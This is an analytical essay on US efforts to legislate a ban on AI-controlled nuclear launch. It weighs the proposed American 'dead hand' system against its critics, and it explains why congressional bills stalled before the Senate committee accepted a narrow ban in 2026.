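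Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's February 27 rejection of Anthropic's contract limits a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development. The evidence is mixed for nuclear weapons, since the dispute was about other uses of AI and the administration reaffirmed the nuclear pledge in May.

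A statute would also give officers and contractors a clearer rule. An officer ordered to connect an AI model to the launch system could refuse the order as unlawful, rather than only object that it violated policy.

Contractors can set their own limits, but these depend on bargaining power. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the White House overruled the Pentagon on the company's contract with the National Security Agency, according to The Cipher Brief. The revised contract dropped the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the processing of data on Americans. The terms therefore depended on which part of the government was negotiating, whereas a statute would set the same nuclear limit for every supplier.

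Some supporters hope that a US law would encourage restraint elsewhere. Thalen's *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke* reports that Ian Stewart, executive director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, suggested in 2023 that a considered approach could convince adversaries to adopt similar policies. A law is a more credible signal than a speech because a president cannot withdraw it alone. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that human control had become more prominent in multilateral talks while national positions remained unclear. A US statute would clarify the US position, but whether any other government would follow is speculation.

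*Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) calls writing human-in-the-loop oversight into US law "essential but insufficient", because AI in nuclear command also brings automation bias, miscalculation and shorter decision times.

### Whether existing policy is enough

One objection is that the executive branch already keeps people in the loop, so a law would change nothing. Stewart, despite his interest in the signal, called the risk of AI launching a nuclear weapon "generally overplayed". Nina Schick, a writer on generative AI, told the same reporter that the bill was an important step but that lawmakers should not take their "eye off the ball". She wanted more attention to AI products already affecting hundreds of millions of people.

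New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden-Xi statement on human control "low-hanging fruit" for a similar reason. It argues that if national leaders would refuse to hand any authority to a computer, it would presumably be the authority to use nuclear weapons.

Supporters can reply that a law against something nobody wants to do has very little downside, and that a mistaken launch, however unlikely, would do enormous harm. This reply works only for a narrowly worded ban, because a broad one could obstruct other uses of AI even if no president ever wanted an automatic launch system.

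The assumption that leaders would never automate a launch is also open to doubt. As New Paradigms Forum acknowledges, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Two American specialists have urged the United States to build a similar system.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack, a problem they called "attack-time compression". A RAND engineer they quoted said a hypersonic cruise missile might give only six minutes of warning, far less than a long-range ballistic missile would. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them.

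Under their proposal, the president would decide in peacetime how to respond to different kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the strike. They said this would go well beyond Perimeter because the system would determine the response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat".

They considered three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, a policy they called "antithetical to American values". Or it could place fast weapons near its adversaries to push them toward arms control, but this would fail if even one nuclear power refused to take part.

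The authors also acknowledged serious problems with their idea. A program cannot be trained on repeated nuclear wars the way it can be trained on repeated games of Go. They called AI's failures "numerous" and wrote that whether the country built such a system or took another path was "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted the country to take the loss of decision time seriously.

The article drew immediate criticism. Matt Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarized the article's proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". The summary is blunt but mostly fair, although the president would have chosen the responses beforehand.

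In his reply, *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) disputed the threat from Russia's new weapons. He argued that the Avangard glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary long-range missile, so leaders would have more warning time, even if they could not tell exactly where it would land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. He thought Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past US missile defenses.

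To hit its target in six minutes, a missile traveling at five times the speed of sound would have to be launched from roughly 340 miles away. An adversary would have to bring a ship, submarine or aircraft that close, which is a real danger for Washington but much less of one for missile fields in Montana.

O'Brien's other main argument was that a launch system would have unreliable information. Before a war, an adversary would feed false data to US sensors, and once fighting began, it would attack the satellites and networks that carry the data. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but a launch system would have no sure way to confirm that what it detected was real. People would struggle with this too, but O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would do better. If engineers made the system cautious enough to ignore doubtful signals, it might be no faster than the people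 it replaced.

He proposed cheaper ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts and restoring the ability of the president's aircraft to refuel in flight. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as British ones do, containing the leader's instructions in case the government is destroyed. A person would still have to judge whether to open it.

This exchange is about whether the United States must retaliate within minutes. O'Brien pointed out that some missile submarines are always at sea. As long as they can survive an attack and receive an order afterwards, the country can deter an enemy without launching on the first warning. It could still lose everyone able to give the order, but more successors and communications links address that danger without an automatic launch.

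### The 2024 revision

Lowther and McGiffin renewed the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, but with more human involvement. After taking office, the president would study a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warnings faster and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice, and he would decide. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and itself authorize the response. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so.

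The authors now explicitly rejected general AI, meaning a system with broad, human-like abilities. Several algorithms of different designs would perform each task, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed. They also pointed out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and so might face the decision without ever having practiced it. Presidents could fix that by joining the exercises, with or without AI.

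Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce false alarms only if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one in a thousand harmless events for an attack. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about only one in a billion. But if they all used the same infrared signal and one misclassified an unusual reflection, the others might too, and the true rate could be much closer to one in a thousand. Designing the algorithms differently would help, but not as much as adding a separate sensor.

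Lowther and McGiffin say their system avoids giving AI "decision-making authority". That is true of manual mode, which most of the proposed bans would allow. In automatic mode, however, the software would decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled. The president would have chosen the response beforehand, without knowing whether the attack was real.

Accounts of Perimeter differ on whether a person makes the final launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin write that, once activated, it treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign of an attack, which leads to the launch of missiles that transmit orders to the nuclear forces. According to another article in War on the Rocks, it passes launch authority to a lower-level official who operates the system, which would mean that even the Soviet Union left the last decision to a person.

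A more recent challenge to the human-in-the-loop rule concerns the quality of decisions rather than their speed. In September 2026, Hill and Gerras asked in the Army War College's online journal whether an AI programmed to minimize human risk could make more compassionate decisions than a leader who only used AI for help. Any answer would be hard to test without data from real nuclear crises. O'Brien had already offered a reply that does not depend on how well the AI performs, quoting a 1970s IBM training document's rule that a computer should not make management decisions because nobody can hold it accountable.

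### Useful AI in warning and communications

A fixed rule could also keep the military from using AI that makes nuclear weapons safer. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that some applications carry little risk because the stakes are small, people have time to review the output, evaluators have clear criteria, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Lin adds that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some settings where controlling access to them is a high priority.

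O'Brien, who opposed automated launch, gave an example of how AI could help intelligence analysts. In 1962 the United States photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, so US leaders planned air strikes and an invasion during the Cuban Missile Crisis without that evidence of warheads on the island. Software that linked the photographs sooner could have given them a strong reason for caution.

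None of the main proposals would clearly stop the military from using AI in this way, but vague wording could discourage it. A program manager who doesn't know whether a tool for rerouting messages counts as part of the "execution" of a launch may abandon it to be safe. Congress could reduce that risk by listing permitted uses, as Gillibrand did for cyber defense.

Other critics worry that the bans leave too much out. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI across the command system may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Lin's criteria could help address both concerns. Maintenance software would pass most of his tests, while a model that judges whether an attack is real would fail at least two, because the stakes are extremely high and there is little time for review. Congress could regulate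 such models closely without slowing down the use of maintenance software.

### The president's powers

An administration could also argue that a ban intrudes on the president's powers as commander in chief, though this objection is weak against a ban on machines that act without the president.

The constitutional objection is stronger against a ban on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, because the ban would prevent a president from switching it on during a crisis to deter an enemy. Supporters could answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies and to make rules for the armed forces, and that Congress often decides what weapons a president has available, even when he wants others. They could also cite the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against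 the will of Congress.

Jackson's reasoning favors a ban but does not settle the question, because he recognized that some powers belong to the president alone. Courts are unlikely to hear such a case, so much would depend on whether the military's lawyers treated the ban as binding.

### Russia and China

Opponents can also argue that a US statute would bind only the United States. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that Russia and China were not constrained by the moral dilemmas that troubled Americans. They cited a retired commander of Russia's missile forces, who had said that Perimeter still worked and had been improved. The 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control is not binding. Lin thinks an international agreement on AI in nuclear weapons is unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

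Yet the ban's main purpose is to prevent a mistaken American launch, and that benefit does not depend on what other countries do. An automatic American launch system would not make a Russian one safer, and if both existed, an error by one could set off the other before anyone could intervene. If Lin is right that a treaty is unlikely, each country's own rules matter more, and he argues that nations can reduce the risks from their own use of AI.

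The objection would be stronger if automation gave an adversary a decisive advantage in speed. For that, the adversary would need a way to destroy US submarines at sea or cut them off from every surviving commander. Congress could change the law if such a threat emerged, although it might not recognize the problem in time.

### Why the bills stalled

No committee chair or negotiator appears to have published a reason for leaving the 2023 bill in committee, denying Lieu's amendment a vote or rewriting the House provision in 2024, so the explanations for these decisions are inferences.

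Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills that members introduce, and the two stand-alone bills of 2023 expired, as most bills do. The NDAA offers better odds, but many proposals compete for a place in it. The National Law Review reported that the 2025 NDAA was expected to be the last chance for AI bills in that Congress, and that the final text left many out. One was the CREATE AI Act, which would have put a national AI research resource into law.

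For the 2024 act, a proposal's chances depended greatly on where members offered it. According to a House summary, the House Armed Services Committee considered more than 760 amendments and adopted 731, or about 96 percent. Members proposed more than 1,300 amendments for the House floor, but the Rules Committee allowed only roughly 370, so most never got a vote. The House adopted 352 of those allowed. The Senate considered more than 944 amendments and adopted 121, about 13 percent.

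These figures exaggerate how easy it is to succeed in committee, because members often hold back proposals that they expect to lose. Even allowing for that, Lieu and Markey seem to have been at a disadvantage because they did not sit on the armed services committees and had to use the harder route of floor amendments. Kim, who was on the House committee, offered his milder proposal there, and a similar requirement became law. But Markey's bill stalled even though Warren, a cosponsor, sat on the Senate committee.

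The proposal's mostly Democratic support probably hurt it in the House, where the Republican-controlled Rules Committee had little reason to give it floor time. That cannot explain why Markey's bill stalled in the Senate, where a Democrat, Jack Reed, chaired the Armed Services Committee when it received the bill. The ban may have been a low priority for Democrats in 2023, when President Biden had already made the pledge and no one was known to be planning an automatic launch system.

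There is good evidence that the Pentagon wants flexibility, but it concerns uses other than nuclear launch. At the May 2026 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Joni Ernst of Iowa, said the department was asking to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out uses he wanted to advance, including battlefield management and directing interceptions. Removing "informing" from the House provision in 2024 suited the Pentagon's plans for AI in warning and planning, but no public record shows that the department asked for the change.

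Another explanation is that the ban was combined with more contested rules. The 2026 Senate bills also limited surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects that had divided the Pentagon and Anthropic, so a Republican could have agreed with the nuclear clause and still refused to cosponsor. But the 2023 bill covered only nuclear weapons and had no Republican cosponsor in the Senate either. And in June 2026, the Senate committee accepted the ban together with rules on the same contested subjects.

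### Why the Senate committee agreed in 2026

The Republican-led committee did not accept the proposal that failed in 2023. The committee's ban covers only the decision to launch and does not require meaningful human control. Republicans could more easily support a narrow ban in a package that also promoted military AI.

The sponsors also held better committee positions. Reed was the committee's senior Democrat and could bargain with its chairman over the whole defense bill, and Slotkin was the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that questioned Michael.

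The administration had given Republicans some political cover. On May 28, 2026, less than two weeks before the committee finished its bill, Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", according to Air Force Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision-making to AI* (2026). He also endorsed Pope Leo XIV's point, in his new encyclical, that people cannot outsource their most important moral decisions to technology.

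Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for limits on military AI, connected the speech to the debate over the defense bill. Its president, Brad Carson, said the White House was "clearly siding with the American public" and claimed that more than three-quarters of Americans want members of the armed forces to make the final call (Rocco, *VP Vance Calls for Human Control Over Lethal Weapons in AI Era*). The group had an interest in presenting the speech as support for such limits.

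Vance was speaking about war in general, and no Republican on the committee appears to have cited his remarks as a reason to accept the ban. Reed and Coons had probably begun negotiating before he spoke. The administration's formal commitment that month to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions was more relevant. Together, the two statements made it hard to portray the ban as an attack on the president's policy.

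Strained relations between Congress and the Pentagon may also have helped. Madeline Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, argues that both chambers used their defense bills to try to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes about the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. The White House also overruled the Pentagon on the National Security Agency contract, which suggested that the administration was not united on how far to limit military AI. A Republican senator could therefore accept some limits without necessarily defying the president.
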